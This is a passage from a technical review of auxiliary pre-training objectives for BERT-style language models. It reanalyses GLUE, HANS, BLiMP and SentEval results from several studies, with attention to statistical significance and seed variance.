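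The baseline is a bigger problem because the printed MLM score of 78.8 is higher than all five repeated runs, which averaged 78.13 and peaked at 78.38. The best combined model, described below, also has a printed score (81.7) above all five of its repeats, which averaged 80.60 and peaked at 81.03. For NSP, the printed 77.5 matches the repeats' average of 77.48.

The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, and a different way of averaging probably doesn't either. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz state that they followed the GLUE rule, under which, as Wang and colleagues explain, a task with two metrics counts as the mean of both. Yet all fifteen averages in the main comparison equal the plain mean of the eight printed scores, with one metric per task. If only the repeats followed the rule, the MLM and NSP scores should have shifted by similar amounts, but the gap is 0.7 points for MLM and zero for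 NSP. Chance isn't a good explanation either, because 78.8 is more than three standard deviations above the mean of the repeats.

All six tasks in the abstract would clear the threshold if measured against 78.13. That comparison is fair only if their scores came from the same procedure as the repeats, and the printed baseline is a reason to doubt that they did. An unexplained shift of 0.7 to 1.1 points is about as large as the FastSent variant's gain. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that results from a single trained model may not hold for the procedure that produced it.

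Keeping the best of three learning rates probably inflated all the scores, especially on small datasets. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the best of many fine-tuning runs scores substantially higher than the average run. Every model here had the same three attempts, so this doesn't favour any particular task, but it makes small gains on RTE or CoLA harder to trust. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) point out in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that when an experiment is too small to detect a modest effect reliably, the gains that reach significance tend to be exaggerated. The highest of fourteen scores is likely to be an overestimate for the same reason.

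### Fifteen more correct answers on RTE

RTE's development set has 277 pairs of texts. The MLM model classified 168 of them correctly and the SOP model 183, so the gain of 5.5 points comes from 15 pairs. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.606\times0.394+0.661\times0.339}{277}}\approx0.041$$

or 4.1 points. The gain is 1.3 standard errors, and the usual standard for significance is about 2.

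The scores aren't really independent, since both models answered the same questions. Card and colleagues describe McNemar's test as the standard method for this case. It uses only the pairs on which one model was right and the other wrong:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Here $b$ counts the pairs that only the SOP model got right and $c$ those that only the baseline got right, so $b-c=15$. The result is significant at the 5% level if $\chi^2$ exceeds 3.84, which means $b+c$ must be at most 57, about a fifth of the dataset. Two independent models with these accuracies would differ on about 129 pairs. The true number is lower, but the paper gives only total scores.

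Scores vary with the random seed as well as with the sample of test items. In *MaBERT* (2026), a briefly trained BERT baseline averaged 57.8 on RTE with a standard deviation of 2.8 points over five seeds, so a 5.5-point difference between two single runs is unremarkable. Training failures are a less likely cause of such a difference. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, studied RTE runs that ended no better than always choosing the most common label, but they found this instability only in larger models, not in BERT-Base.

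The evidence for SOP is stronger across the other models than in its own 15 pairs. Eight models trained on the order of passages: SOP, adjacent sentence prediction and six models that combined SOP with other tasks. All eight scored at least 66.1 on RTE, while the thirteen models without an ordering task scored 63.5 or less. These results all come from the same 277 pairs, so a quirk of that dataset could affect all of them, but random variation between training runs is a poor explanation for the gap between the two groups.

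On the official test set of 3,000 pairs, a longer-trained combined model scored 66.9 and its MLM baseline scored 59.2, a difference of about six standard errors. The combined model also trained on two other tasks, so the test score alone can't isolate the effect of SOP, but together with the development scores it is good evidence that training on order helps with RTE.

### Combining the tasks

For the combined models, Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz chose the Quick Thoughts variant, SOP and TF-IDF alongside MLM. They left out the FastSent variant and term frequency because each resembled a higher-scoring task. They chose SOP over adjacent sentence prediction because SOP's two passages always belong together.

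| Method | Is MLM in every step? | CoLA | RTE | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum all the losses | yes | 49.4 | 70.8 | 81.4 |
| Add tasks one by one, summing the losses so far | yes | 50.6 | 69.3 | 80.6 |
| Alternate between all four tasks | no | 44.3 | 70.4 | 79.4 |
| Alternate between the auxiliary tasks | yes | 55.3 | 68.6 | 81.3 |
| Staged schedule for all four tasks | no | 40.3 | 66.8 | 78.4 |
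| Staged schedule for the auxiliary tasks | yes | 53.9 | 70.4 | 81.7 |

The staged schedule is ERNIE 2.0's continual multi-task learning. Each stage introduces a new task and gives it most of the training, while the earlier tasks continue with smaller shares. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz inferred the details from an example. For $N$ tasks and $T$ tokens in total, the basic share is

$$C=\frac{T}{N(N+1)}$$

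In stage $i$ the new task gets $(i+1)C$ tokens and each earlier task gets $C$. With three auxiliary tasks and 10 billion tokens, $C$ is 0.83 billion. The first task trains on 1.67 billion tokens in stage one and 0.83 billion in each later stage. The second starts with 2.5 billion in stage two and the third with 3.33 billion in stage three, so each task gets 3.33 billion in total. Sun and colleagues designed the schedule to stop the model from forgetting earlier tasks. In their test, a model trained on four tasks one after another scored 77.3 on MNLI. Training on all four throughout gave 78.7, and the staged schedule gave 79.0.

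Including MLM in every step raised the average by 1.9 points when the tasks alternated and by 3.3 points under the staged schedule. Without MLM in every step, the staged model scored slightly lower than MLM alone. StephAO makes this setting the default in the study's published software, *Code for "On Losses for Modern Language Models"*, and calls it "highly recommended".

The most likely reason is the amount of MLM training. When four tasks take turns, MLM gets a quarter of the steps, or 2.5 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. Under the staged schedule, any task introduced before the last stage gets only an eighth of the tokens in that final stage. To find out whether simultaneous training has a benefit of its own, researchers would have to train the alternating model until it had seen as many tokens under MLM as the simultaneous model. The recommendation still holds in practice, because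 one pass through the encoder can be used to compute both losses.

Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz write that the combined models keep the Quick Thoughts variant's high CoLA score and SOP's high RTE score. All six did well on RTE, but only two kept the gain on CoLA. The other four, including the one that summed all the losses, scored below the MLM baseline's 51.5. They report no models with just two of the three auxiliary tasks, so it's unclear whether the best result needs all three.

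The overall gain from combining tasks is the best-supported improvement in the study. Among the repeated runs, the worst combined run (80.30) beat the best MLM run by almost two points, and the corrected p-value was about one in a million.

### Training on 32 billion tokens

Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz then trained the best combination and an MLM baseline on 32 billion tokens and submitted both to the official GLUE test server. The table includes the published BERT-Base for comparison.

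| Model | Training tokens | MNLI | QNLI | CoLA | STS-B | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLM only | 32 billion | 81.8 | 87.1 | 45.3 | 80.6 | 59.2 | 76.1 |
| Combined tasks | 32 billion | 83.8 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 83.4 | 66.9 | 80.1 |
| BERT-Base | 137 billion | 84.6 | 90.5 | 52.1 | 85.8 | 66.4 | 79.6 |

The combined model beat its baseline on every task. CoLA and RTE account for well over half of the four-point gain in the average score, as expected from the development scores. Unlike the benefit of the NSP loss, the advantage didn't fade with longer training. On the development sets, it was 2.9 points after 10 billion tokens and 3.2 after 32 billion.

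The combined model's half-point lead over BERT-Base comes from averaging the scores differently. BERT-Base's 79.6 is the plain mean of its nine printed scores (MNLI has two), and the same calculation gives 79.6 for the combined model. Including both metrics for tasks that have two gives BERT-Base an average of 80.0, based on its test results in *ERNIE 2.0*, and the combined model 80.1. The combined model therefore only matched BERT-Base, but it used less than a quarter of the training tokens.

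They also tested both models on SuperGLUE, a harder set of eight tasks, where the combined model averaged 58.7 and the baseline 55.7. On two of the tasks, both models always gave the most common answer and so tied. On a third, the reading-comprehension task MultiRC, only the baseline did this, so its 4.2-point deficit there isn't a comparison between two working classifiers. The combined model beat the baseline on each of the other five tasks, by 2.8 to 5.1 points.

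### Topic clusters, key words and deeper semantics

Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz offer three explanations for the gains. They suggest that the matching tasks group passages on similar topics into loose clusters and make their vectors easier to distinguish, that the frequency tasks teach the model which words matter, and that SOP and adjacent sentence prediction require a deeper understanding of how language is structured. All three explanations are about what the model represents, but the only evidence for them is scores after fine-tuning. The study includes no probes or measurements of the vectors.

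The clustering explanation doesn't fit the results very well. The matching tasks had their most distinctive effect on CoLA, and knowing a sentence's topic doesn't help in judging its grammar. On STS-B, which tests similarity of meaning, the Quick Thoughts variant gained 1.3 points while SOP gained 2.5, though STS-B isn't a direct test of clustering because the fine-tuned model reads both sentences together. The way each task trains the [CLS] vector may explain the results better. The matching tasks train it to summarise one passage, which is the form of input CoLA uses, while SOP trains it to compare two. But the sentence-corruption task also trains [CLS] to judge whether a sentence is intact, which seems even closer to CoLA, and it lowered the CoLA score by 4.9 points. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz suspect that the harm from the damaged input outweighed the benefit of the task.

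A model can also solve a matching task without clustering by meaning. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes language models whose layers were trained with a contrastive loss to pick out their own future hidden states from a set of candidates. One model reached a loss of 0.09, compared with 8.3 for guessing, but it did so by encoding positions in the text, and its word predictions remained very poor. When next-word prediction was part of the auxiliary loss, the model still relied on position and on rough "fingerprints" of each document. The setting differs from BERT's, and position can't help the Quick Thoughts variant pick a continuation, but fingerprints could, since names, spelling and style would often be enough to match two passages from the same document.

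Word importance could plausibly explain why predicting TF-IDF helped, but it does not fit term frequency well, because the most frequent words are ones like *the*, which a measure of importance should discount. Yet the two tasks had almost identical effects across GLUE. Both may have helped because they require the model to estimate what the rest of the document contains.

SOP's advantage on RTE appears real, but the other inference tasks don't show a special benefit from order. On QNLI, SOP gained 2.5 points and TF-IDF gained 2.7. On MNLI, which has far more training examples than RTE, SOP scored 80.9, adjacent sentence prediction 80.4, and predicting capital letters 81.1. Training on order may give the model a better starting point for comparing two texts, which would help when labels are scarce but hardly at all when there are enough for the model to learn the comparison during fine-tuning.

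Some of the effects may come from changes to the input rather than from the auxiliary losses. SOP presents passages in swapped order, and the matching tasks encode each passage alone, so both change the text available for predicting masked words. StephAO includes a control that keeps a task's input format but sets its loss to zero. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz published results from this control for NSP but not for any of the tasks that raised the scores.

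## Four kinds of test on one small corpus

Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz judged their fourteen auxiliary tasks only by scores after fine-tuning. In *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023), Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues tried only next sentence prediction (NSP) and sentence order prediction (SOP), but gave every model four kinds of test. Training with NSP slightly raised the average score on four GLUE tasks but lowered accuracy on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on words that two sentences share.

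### The British National Corpus

Every model in the main comparison was pre-trained on the British National Corpus, a collection of late twentieth-century British English. About nine tenths of it is written text, such as newspapers, novels, letters and essays, and the rest is transcribed speech. Samuel and colleagues also used the same tokenizer, fine-tuning procedure and architecture (LTG-BERT, a modified 12-layer BERT) for every model.

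A small corpus is a reasonable place to test whether a second objective helps. The British National Corpus has 100 million words, about a thirtieth of BERT's training text, but Samuel and colleagues trained for about as many tokens as BERT, so each model went through the corpus about a thousand times. By then a model may have little left to learn from predicting masked words, and a different task might still teach it something new from the same text. Samuel and colleagues expected a second objective to help but concluded that it didn't.

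### What the four tests measure

The GLUE average in their main comparison covers MNLI, MRPC, QNLI and SST-2, each after fine-tuning.

HANS tests a model already trained on MNLI, without further training. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated its 30,000 pairs from templates. Some pairs swap two people, as in the premise *The doctors visited the lawyer* and the hypothesis *The lawyer visited the doctors*, where the matching words wrongly suggest entailment. Others test whether the model treats any unbroken run of words from the premise as entailed. *The senator near the lawyer danced* contains *the lawyer danced* but doesn't entail it. A third group does the same with complete clauses, such as *the actor slept* in a premise that begins *If the actor slept*.

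The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. Training on MNLI does little to discourage the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples where word overlap predicts the right label and only 261 where it predicts the wrong one.

In edge probing, the probe receives the frozen model's vectors for one or two words or phrases and predicts a label. The five tasks cover parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, types of name, roles in an event (who did what to whom), and whether two expressions refer to the same thing.

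BLiMP needs no further training at all. It consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ slightly, with only one grammatical sentence in each. A pair of this kind might be *The umbrellas are wet* and *The umbrellas is wet*. Samuel and colleagues masked each token of a sentence in turn and added up the log probabilities that the model gave to the hidden tokens:

$$\text{PLL}(s)=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(s_t\mid s_{\setminus t})$$

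Here $s_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence without token $t$. The model is right if the grammatical sentence gets the higher total, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

### A higher average and a lower HANS score

The figures after ± are standard deviations over five evaluation runs. BLiMP has none because its scoring involves no training.

| Training objective | GLUE, four tasks | HANS | Edge probing | BLiMP |
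|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLM | 88.2 ± 0.5 | 64.4 ± 1.3 | 95.3 | 83.4 |
| MLM and NSP | 88.6 ± 0.5 | 60.5 ± 1.2 | 95.3 | 83.3 |
| MLM and SOP | 88.3 ± 0.4 | 64.2 ± 1.9 | 95.1 | 82.2 |
| MLM with span masking | 89.2 ± 0.5 | 65.6 ± 0.5 | 95.2 | 84.2 |
| None (random weights) | 68.5 ± 0.8 | 49.7 ± 0.3 | 73.1 | 50.0 |

NSP raised the GLUE average by 0.4 points but lowered the HANS score by 3.9, so GLUE alone would not have shown the harm. The GLUE gain comes mostly from MRPC, where the model got about six more of the 408 pairs right. The overall HANS score understates the loss, because models are nearly always right on the half of the pairs where the shortcut works. If they got 98% of those right, accuracy on the other half fell from about 31% with MLM alone to about 23% with NSP.

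Span masking, which changes how tokens are masked without adding a second objective, did best on three of the four tests. The model still predicts 15% of the tokens, but they are masked in short runs averaging about two tokens, much as in Joshi and colleagues' SpanBERT. The model then gets fewer clues from neighbouring pieces of a word or phrase, so it has to use more distant context.

### The other ten tasks

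Samuel and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 14 tasks from GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. In their detailed results, both sentence-level objectives beat MLM by more than two points over all 14 tasks. This doesn't fit well with their claim that NSP is unnecessary, "at least for the tasks evaluated in this paper". In the table, WiC tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

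| Task | Training examples | MLM | With NSP | With SOP | Span masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 800 | 59.2 | 72.0 | 62.8 | 59.4 |
| RTE | 2,490 | 60.7 | 66.5 | 69.7 | 60.5 |
| WiC | 5,428 | 66.5 | 70.8 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| STS-B | 5,749 | 87.4 | 89.5 | 89.1 | 88.0 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 85.1 | 85.2 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Average of all 14 | | 73.6 | 76.7 | 76.2 | 75.1 |

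Some of these test sets are tiny (COPA has 100 questions), but the gain on RTE is hard to dismiss. Samuel and colleagues trained seven models without a sentence-level objective, varying the masking, the corpus or the length of training. Those seven scored between 56.8 and 62.4 on RTE, well below the models trained with NSP and SOP, and they all scored below both on STS-B too. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz also found that SOP improved the RTE score, using different text and a different architecture, but in their experiments NSP lowered it.

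The gains in the table are on tasks with fewer than 6,000 training examples. Neither objective made much difference on MNLI, which tests entailment as RTE does but has over 150 times as many examples. Like Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz's SOP results, this suggests that the objectives give a model a head start in comparing texts, which matters only when labeled examples are scarce. Part of the gain may come from the classifier's input, since Samuel and colleagues used the [CLS] vector, which MLM alone leaves untrained. Fine-tuning the same models with the average of the token vectors instead would show how much of the RTE gain depends on [CLS].

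### Is the fall on HANS real?

HANS scores can vary widely between fine-tuning runs of the same model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one published BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, like the one about the doctors and the lawyer, they scored from 0% to 66%, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

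That weakens Xu and colleagues' earlier result, in which their three-label model beat BERT by 20 points on swapped pairs, because two fine-tuning runs of the same BERT could easily differ by as much. Unless their figure averages many runs, it is weak evidence for the objective's effect.

The overall HANS score is steadier than any one type of pair. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, fine-tuned several models ten times each and found a standard deviation of 1.5 points for the 12-layer BERT on HANS, compared with 0.24 on MNLI. They traced the instability to predictions that change together. If $a_i$ is 1 when the model gets pair $i$ right and 0 otherwise, the variance of the accuracy over $n$ pairs is

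$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i\right)=\frac{1}{n^2}\left(\sum_i\text{Var}(a_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}\text{Cov}(a_i,a_j)\right)$$

If the 30,000 pairs were independent, the second sum would be zero and the standard deviation would be at most 0.29 points. But HANS has a thousand pairs from each of 30 templates, and when a model's answer to one pair changes, its answers to many similar pairs tend to change too.

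Even so, luck in fine-tuning is a poor explanation for the fall with NSP. Each score is a mean of five runs, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.28^2+1.24^2}{5}}\approx0.8$$

and a fall of 3.9 points is nearly five times that. The weak point is pre-training. Samuel and colleagues changed the random seed only for fine-tuning, so all five runs with NSP started from one pre-trained model, and all five without it from another. More fine-tuning runs would measure the difference between those two models more precisely, but they couldn't show whether NSP caused it.

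McCoy and colleagues suspected that results would vary even more if pre-training were repeated too. Evidence from other tasks supports this. Sellam and colleagues repeated BERT's pre-training with different seeds and measured gender bias in how the models resolved pronouns. The seeds' average bias scores had a standard deviation of 0.11, about twice the value expected if the pre-training seed made no difference.

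The newest evidence, from a much more artificial setting, is Yang and Park's *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026). They pre-trained a small transformer 278 times on statements about the positions of cities, such as the distance between two of them, and the final losses were all within 5% of each other. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles, with each example using cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world. On examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. They repeated fine-tuning with 14 seeds for seven of the models, and the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pre-training seed. These aren't masked language models, so the effect may not be the same size on HANS. But it is plainly risky to draw conclusions about an objective from one model pre-trained on it.

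How much would HANS have to vary between pre-training seeds to explain the fall? Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation due to pre-training. The fall exceeds two standard errors only if

$$2\sqrt{2\sigma^2+0.8^2}<3.9$$

which means $\sigma$ must be below about 1.3 points. Nobody has measured $\sigma$ for this recipe, but the models without a sentence-level objective give a rough idea. Leaving out one that trained for only a quarter of the usual steps, six of them scored between 62.4 and 65.6 on HANS, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Part of that comes from differences in masking, text and training length. So the NSP model's 60.5 is lower than any of the six, which makes a real effect plausible, but the evidence is borderline.

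If NSP did cause the fall, the model may have learned to rely on shared words, which often works for NSP but fails on HANS. Relying on shared words doesn't work for SOP, which left the HANS score almost unchanged. NSP may also have held back the model's general learning. HANS scores rose steadily with training, from 58.6 at a quarter of the usual steps to 65.3 at double, and the NSP model's score falls between those of the quarter-length and half-length models. However, it scored higher than both on MNLI. The study also has no model trained on NSP's pairs without the NSP loss, so even a real fall could come from splitting the text rather than from the loss.

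### What edge probing and BLiMP can detect

The edge-probing scores barely moved, but this is weak evidence about whole sentences. The classifier gets vectors for words and phrases, and none of the five tasks involves a vector for the sentence or a relation between two statements. The scores are also close to the ceiling. Cutting training to a quarter lowered the average only from 95.3 to 95.0, so a modest change in what the model represents could easily leave the scores almost unchanged. A network with random weights still scores 73.1, because the classifier itself learns a good deal from the labels.

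One of the five tasks, classifying roles in an event, helps in interpreting HANS because it requires identifying who did what to whom, as the swapped pairs do. The classifier scored 92.4 with or without NSP, so the NSP model doesn't seem to have lost that information, at least at the level of words. A real drop on HANS would more likely reflect how the fine-tuned model uses that information.

BLiMP also tests grammar within single sentences. Its advantage is that the pre-trained model does the task directly, without labelled examples that could obscure what it already knew. But the result depends on how well the scoring method matches the pre-training. Hiding whole words in pre-training, instead of single tokens, lowered the BLiMP score from 83.4 to 80.1, while the GLUE score rose slightly. Samuel and colleagues attribute the drop to the scoring method, which hides one piece of a word and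 leaves the others visible, a pattern that model had never seen.

SOP was the only sentence-level objective that changed the score notably, with a fall of 1.2 points. The largest losses were on irregular verb forms (4.8 points) and on words such as *ever* that normally need a negation or question (3.6 points). The fall may be real, since changing the length of training moved the overall score by only 0.3 points, but it comes from comparing only two pre-trained models.

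### BabyLM entries in 2025 and 2026

Most later comparisons at this scale come from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on 100 million words or fewer. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) bases the limit on the number of words children hear by age 12. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tracks for 100 million and 10 million words and adds one for English, Dutch and Chinese. Since 2025, models may go through the text only about ten times, compared with about a thousand in Samuel and colleagues' study. They are therefore less likely to have learned all they can from the text through masked word prediction.

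New training objectives have done well in the BabyLM Challenge, but mostly ones that train the model to predict words. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that the best entries changed the architecture or the training procedure. None of the winning approaches they list is a task about pairs of passages. The previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, builds on LTG-BERT, keeping its span masking and adding left-to-right prediction as a second objective.

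Edman and Fraser (2025), in *Mask and You Shall Receive*, improved masked word prediction without adding a second objective. During training, their model hides tokens less often once it can predict them well. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), this method won the 2025 ranking for language tasks with 10 million words of training text. Like the span-masking result, this suggests that choosing hidden words better can compete with adding a second objective when text is scarce.

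One 2026 entry, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil), did add an auxiliary objective. Its left-to-right models also learned to predict their own next hidden state. With 10 million words, this raised BLiMP scores by 0.83 points in a matched comparison. With 100 million, the model with the added objective scored higher on five of seven fine-tuned tasks, although the two models also differed in size.

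Brasoveanu and colleagues are unusually open about how much their results vary with the random seed. At 100 million words, the two objectives differed by 0.06 points on BLiMP when they shared a seed, while the model without the extra objective varied by 1.03 points across three seeds. That range is nearly as large as the drop in BLiMP score with SOP in the British National Corpus study. On a test of tracking which objects are in which box, two of the three seeds scored 20.8 and the third scored 33.6. If the third had been the only run of a new objective, the objective would have seemed to improve the score by almost 13 points.

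## Meaningless targets and left-to-right prediction

Most of the auxiliary objectives discussed so far changed scores by only a few points, often less than changing the seed or read-out did. Perhaps the objective hardly matters, and a model learns much the same from any task that makes it process enough text. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, tested this idea by replacing masked language modelling (MLM) altogether. Some of their models predicted a number computed from the hidden word's spelling, or a label picked at random, instead of the word itself.

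### Numbers in place of words

Alajrami and Aletras trained BERT at three sizes on books and Wikipedia, with one objective per model. Four of their five tasks hide 15% of the tokens and differ in what the model must predict about them. In MLM, it predicts the token itself. In the first-character task, it predicts which of 29 classes the token's first character belongs to (the 26 letters, digits, punctuation, and everything else). In the character-code task, it adds up the numbers that computers use to store the token's characters and predicts the remainder after dividing the sum by 5. In the fourth task, the target is a random label from 0 to 4.

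The fifth task, manipulated word detection, replaces tokens instead of masking them. Some replacements come from the same passage and others are random tokens from the vocabulary, and the model has to identify the replaced tokens. The table shows the GLUE averages.

| Target | Classes | 12 layers | 8 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden token (MLM) | whole vocabulary | 79.8 | 76.4 | 74.7 |
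| Original, shuffled or random token | 3 | 79.8 | 75.7 | 72.5 |
| First character | 29 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| Character codes modulo 5 | 5 | 75.2 | 72.9 | 70.4 |
| Random label | 5 | 56.4 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

A score of 75.2 from character codes looks astonishing. The codes of *soaked* add up to 631, so its label is 1, while *drenched* gets 4, and *late* and *alone* both get 2. Nobody could learn English from such labels. But each label is a fixed function $a(v)$ of the hidden word $v$, so the best possible prediction of label $k$ is

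$$p(k\mid\tilde{x})=\sum_{v:\,a(v)=k}p(v\mid\tilde{x})$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the altered passage, as before. The terms on the right are the probabilities that MLM trains a model to estimate. A model that gives *soaked* a probability of 0.5 can give label 1 at least 0.5, and to do that it has to use the rain and the umbrella.

The character-code task is therefore MLM with a coarser target. Each label carries at most $\log_2 5\approx2.3$ bits of information about the hidden word, compared with at most 4.9 bits for a first character and 15.6 for a token from a vocabulary of 50,000. The three tasks rank in the same order by GLUE score. Alajrami and Aletras call the character-code task "non-linguistically motivated", which is true of the label, but a model still needs linguistic knowledge to predict it.

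### Random labels

Labels randomly redrawn each time carry no information about the passage. A model can do no better than give each label a probability of one fifth for every passage, so learning about language would not improve its predictions.

Pre-training a 12-layer BERT on random labels barely helped it on MNLI, QNLI and SST-2, where it scored 67.5, 63.3 and 81.7. For comparison, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, fine-tuned a RoBERTa from random starting weights, and it scored 65.7, 62.2 and 82.0 on the same tasks.

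The smaller models don't fit this pattern. The 8-layer model trained on random labels scored 81.4 on QNLI, and its correlation on STS-B was 76.9, compared with 23.3 for the 12-layer model. A small model shouldn't learn more from noise than a large one. The learning rate probably explains part of the difference, since Alajrami and Aletras used $5\times10^{-6}$ for the 12-layer random model and $10^{-4}$, twenty times as much, for the smaller ones and for MLM. The 56.4 may reflect that learning rate as much as the labels.

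It's still odd that the smaller models did so well. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the models learned which words occur together, but it's hard to see how labels unrelated to the text could teach that. Their description doesn't rule out that the software instead gave each vocabulary item one fixed random label. The task would then be another coarser form of MLM, and scores a few points below those for character codes would be unsurprising.

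### The SentEval probes

Alajrami and Aletras then probed the frozen models with nine tasks from SentEval, a toolkit for testing sentence vectors. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 for testing. They fed the [CLS] vector from one layer at a time to a small neural classifier, and the table gives the classifier's accuracy at the best layer of the 12-layer models. They took the figures in the last two columns from an earlier study of the published BERT, which was trained with next sentence prediction (NSP), and of an untrained copy.

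| What the classifier must decide | MLM | Manipulated words | Character codes | Random labels | Published BERT | Untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the sentence? | 96.0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 95.0 | 96.2 | 92.5 |
| How deep is its parse tree? | 41.5 | 45.2 | 43.3 | 39.6 | 41.3 | 29.8 |
| Which phrases form its top level? | 76.9 | 83.6 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 84.1 | 55.2 |
| Did two neighbouring words change places? | 86.5 | 91.3 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 87.0 | 50.1 |
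| Is the main verb past or present? | 88.5 | 87.8 | 88.7 | 72.1 | 90.0 | 63.8 |
| Is the subject singular or plural? | 87.4 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 67.4 |
| Is the object singular or plural? | 83.8 | 84.5 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 82.2 | 63.7 |
| Is one noun or verb a substitute? | 61.7 | 59.6 | 54.0 | 50.4 | 65.2 | 50.6 |
| Did two joined clauses change places? | 65.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 63.3 | 78.7 | 50.3 |

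Character codes beat MLM on six of the nine probes, though only by 0.2 points on tense. (In the paper's text, the 83.6 for top-level phrases is MLM's score, but in its table that score belongs to manipulated word detection, so the non-linguistic targets did better against MLM than the text suggests.) Random labels scored far lower on most probes, with 68.9 against 86.5 on word inversion. The random-label model still beat the untrained BERT on word inversion by almost 19 points, but the untrained score comes from a different team's experiment.

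The character-code model did only slightly worse than MLM on grammar, but it fell furthest behind at detecting a substituted noun or verb, scoring 54.0 against MLM's 61.7, where guessing gives 50. Of the nine tasks, this one depends most on whether a sentence makes sense. SentEval also classes tense and number as semantic, but in English a single word often reveals them.

The 8-layer models give another reason to doubt the easier probes. The model trained on random labels scored higher than the MLM model on tense (86.1 against 85.9) and object number (85.7 against 83.7), but lower on word inversion (74.2 against 80.8) and substituted words (51.3 against 56.1). If the labels really were random, tense accuracy is weak evidence of what a model learned from its objective, at least without a control task to measure how much the classifier learned by itself.

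Alajrami and Aletras conclude that data and model size may matter more than the objective, but their results give this little support. Cutting the model from 12 layers to 4 lowered the GLUE average under MLM by 5.1 points, and switching from MLM to character codes at 12 layers lowered it by 4.6, so changing the objective hurt about as much as removing two thirds of the layers. Every model was trained on the same text, so the experiment can't show how much data matters.

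### Probing a vector that nothing trained

All nine probes read the [CLS] vector, but none of the five objectives trains that vector to represent the sentence, so the probes can find only information that reached it from the word positions. In the first-character model, the word-inversion probe scored 50.0% in each of the first six layers, then rose to 85.0% by layer 11. With MLM, accuracy on sentence length fell from 96.0% at layer 2 to 73.9% at layer 12, while manipulated word detection kept it at 90.1%. Earlier comparisons of read-outs raise the serious possibility that two objectives could produce equally informative word vectors but differ in how much of that information reaches [CLS].

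In the published BERT, by contrast, NSP trained the [CLS] vector. That model scored 78.7 on clause inversion, 13 points above MLM alone, but it also trained for about 40 passes over its text, whereas Alajrami and Aletras trained their models for ten or fewer.

Longer training is probably not the whole explanation. The published BERT was within half a point of the MLM model on word inversion and tree depth, which should also benefit from more training. Sinha and colleagues ran the same probe on a RoBERTa that never had NSP but had processed about fifty times as many sequences as Alajrami and Aletras's models, and it scored 70.9. That score comes from the last layer only and from a different recipe, so it is only a hint. NSP may well have put information about clause order into the [CLS] vector, which would be surprising because its false pairs never involve a change of order. Settling this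 would require two BERTs trained identically except for NSP, with probes on both the token average and [CLS].

### How much of the word to predict

Yamaguchi, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2021) introduced the first-character and manipulated-word tasks in *Frustratingly Simple Pretraining Alternatives to Masked Language Modeling*. They pretrained models on each objective for up to five days on two GPUs. With 12 layers, manipulated word detection averaged 79.2 on GLUE and MLM 77.6, though MLM was ahead on SQuAD (84.8 against 83.5). It also scored higher on GLUE at both smaller model sizes.

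That advantage disappeared in Alajrami and Aletras's experiment, which trained each objective for the same number of steps. The two tasks tied with 12 layers, and MLM won by 0.7 points with 8 layers and by 2.2 with 4. Faster training steps could explain some of the earlier lead, but the 2021 study also found a lead after similar numbers of passes over the text, so the two studies don't quite agree.

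The weakest task was detecting shuffled words alone, which scored 71.2 with 12 layers and 77.8 with 8. Oddly, the shallower model did better, as it did with random labels. The 12-layer model's loss took a long time to start falling, so its low score reflects slow optimisation within five days of training more than the value of the task.

Yamaguchi later tested directly whether a richer target helps. Yamaguchi, Ozaki and colleagues (2023), in *How does the task complexity of masked pretraining objectives affect downstream performance?*, trained 12-layer BERTs to predict the first or last $n$ characters of each hidden token. A larger $n$ brings the task closer to MLM without changing the input. The results for first characters were:

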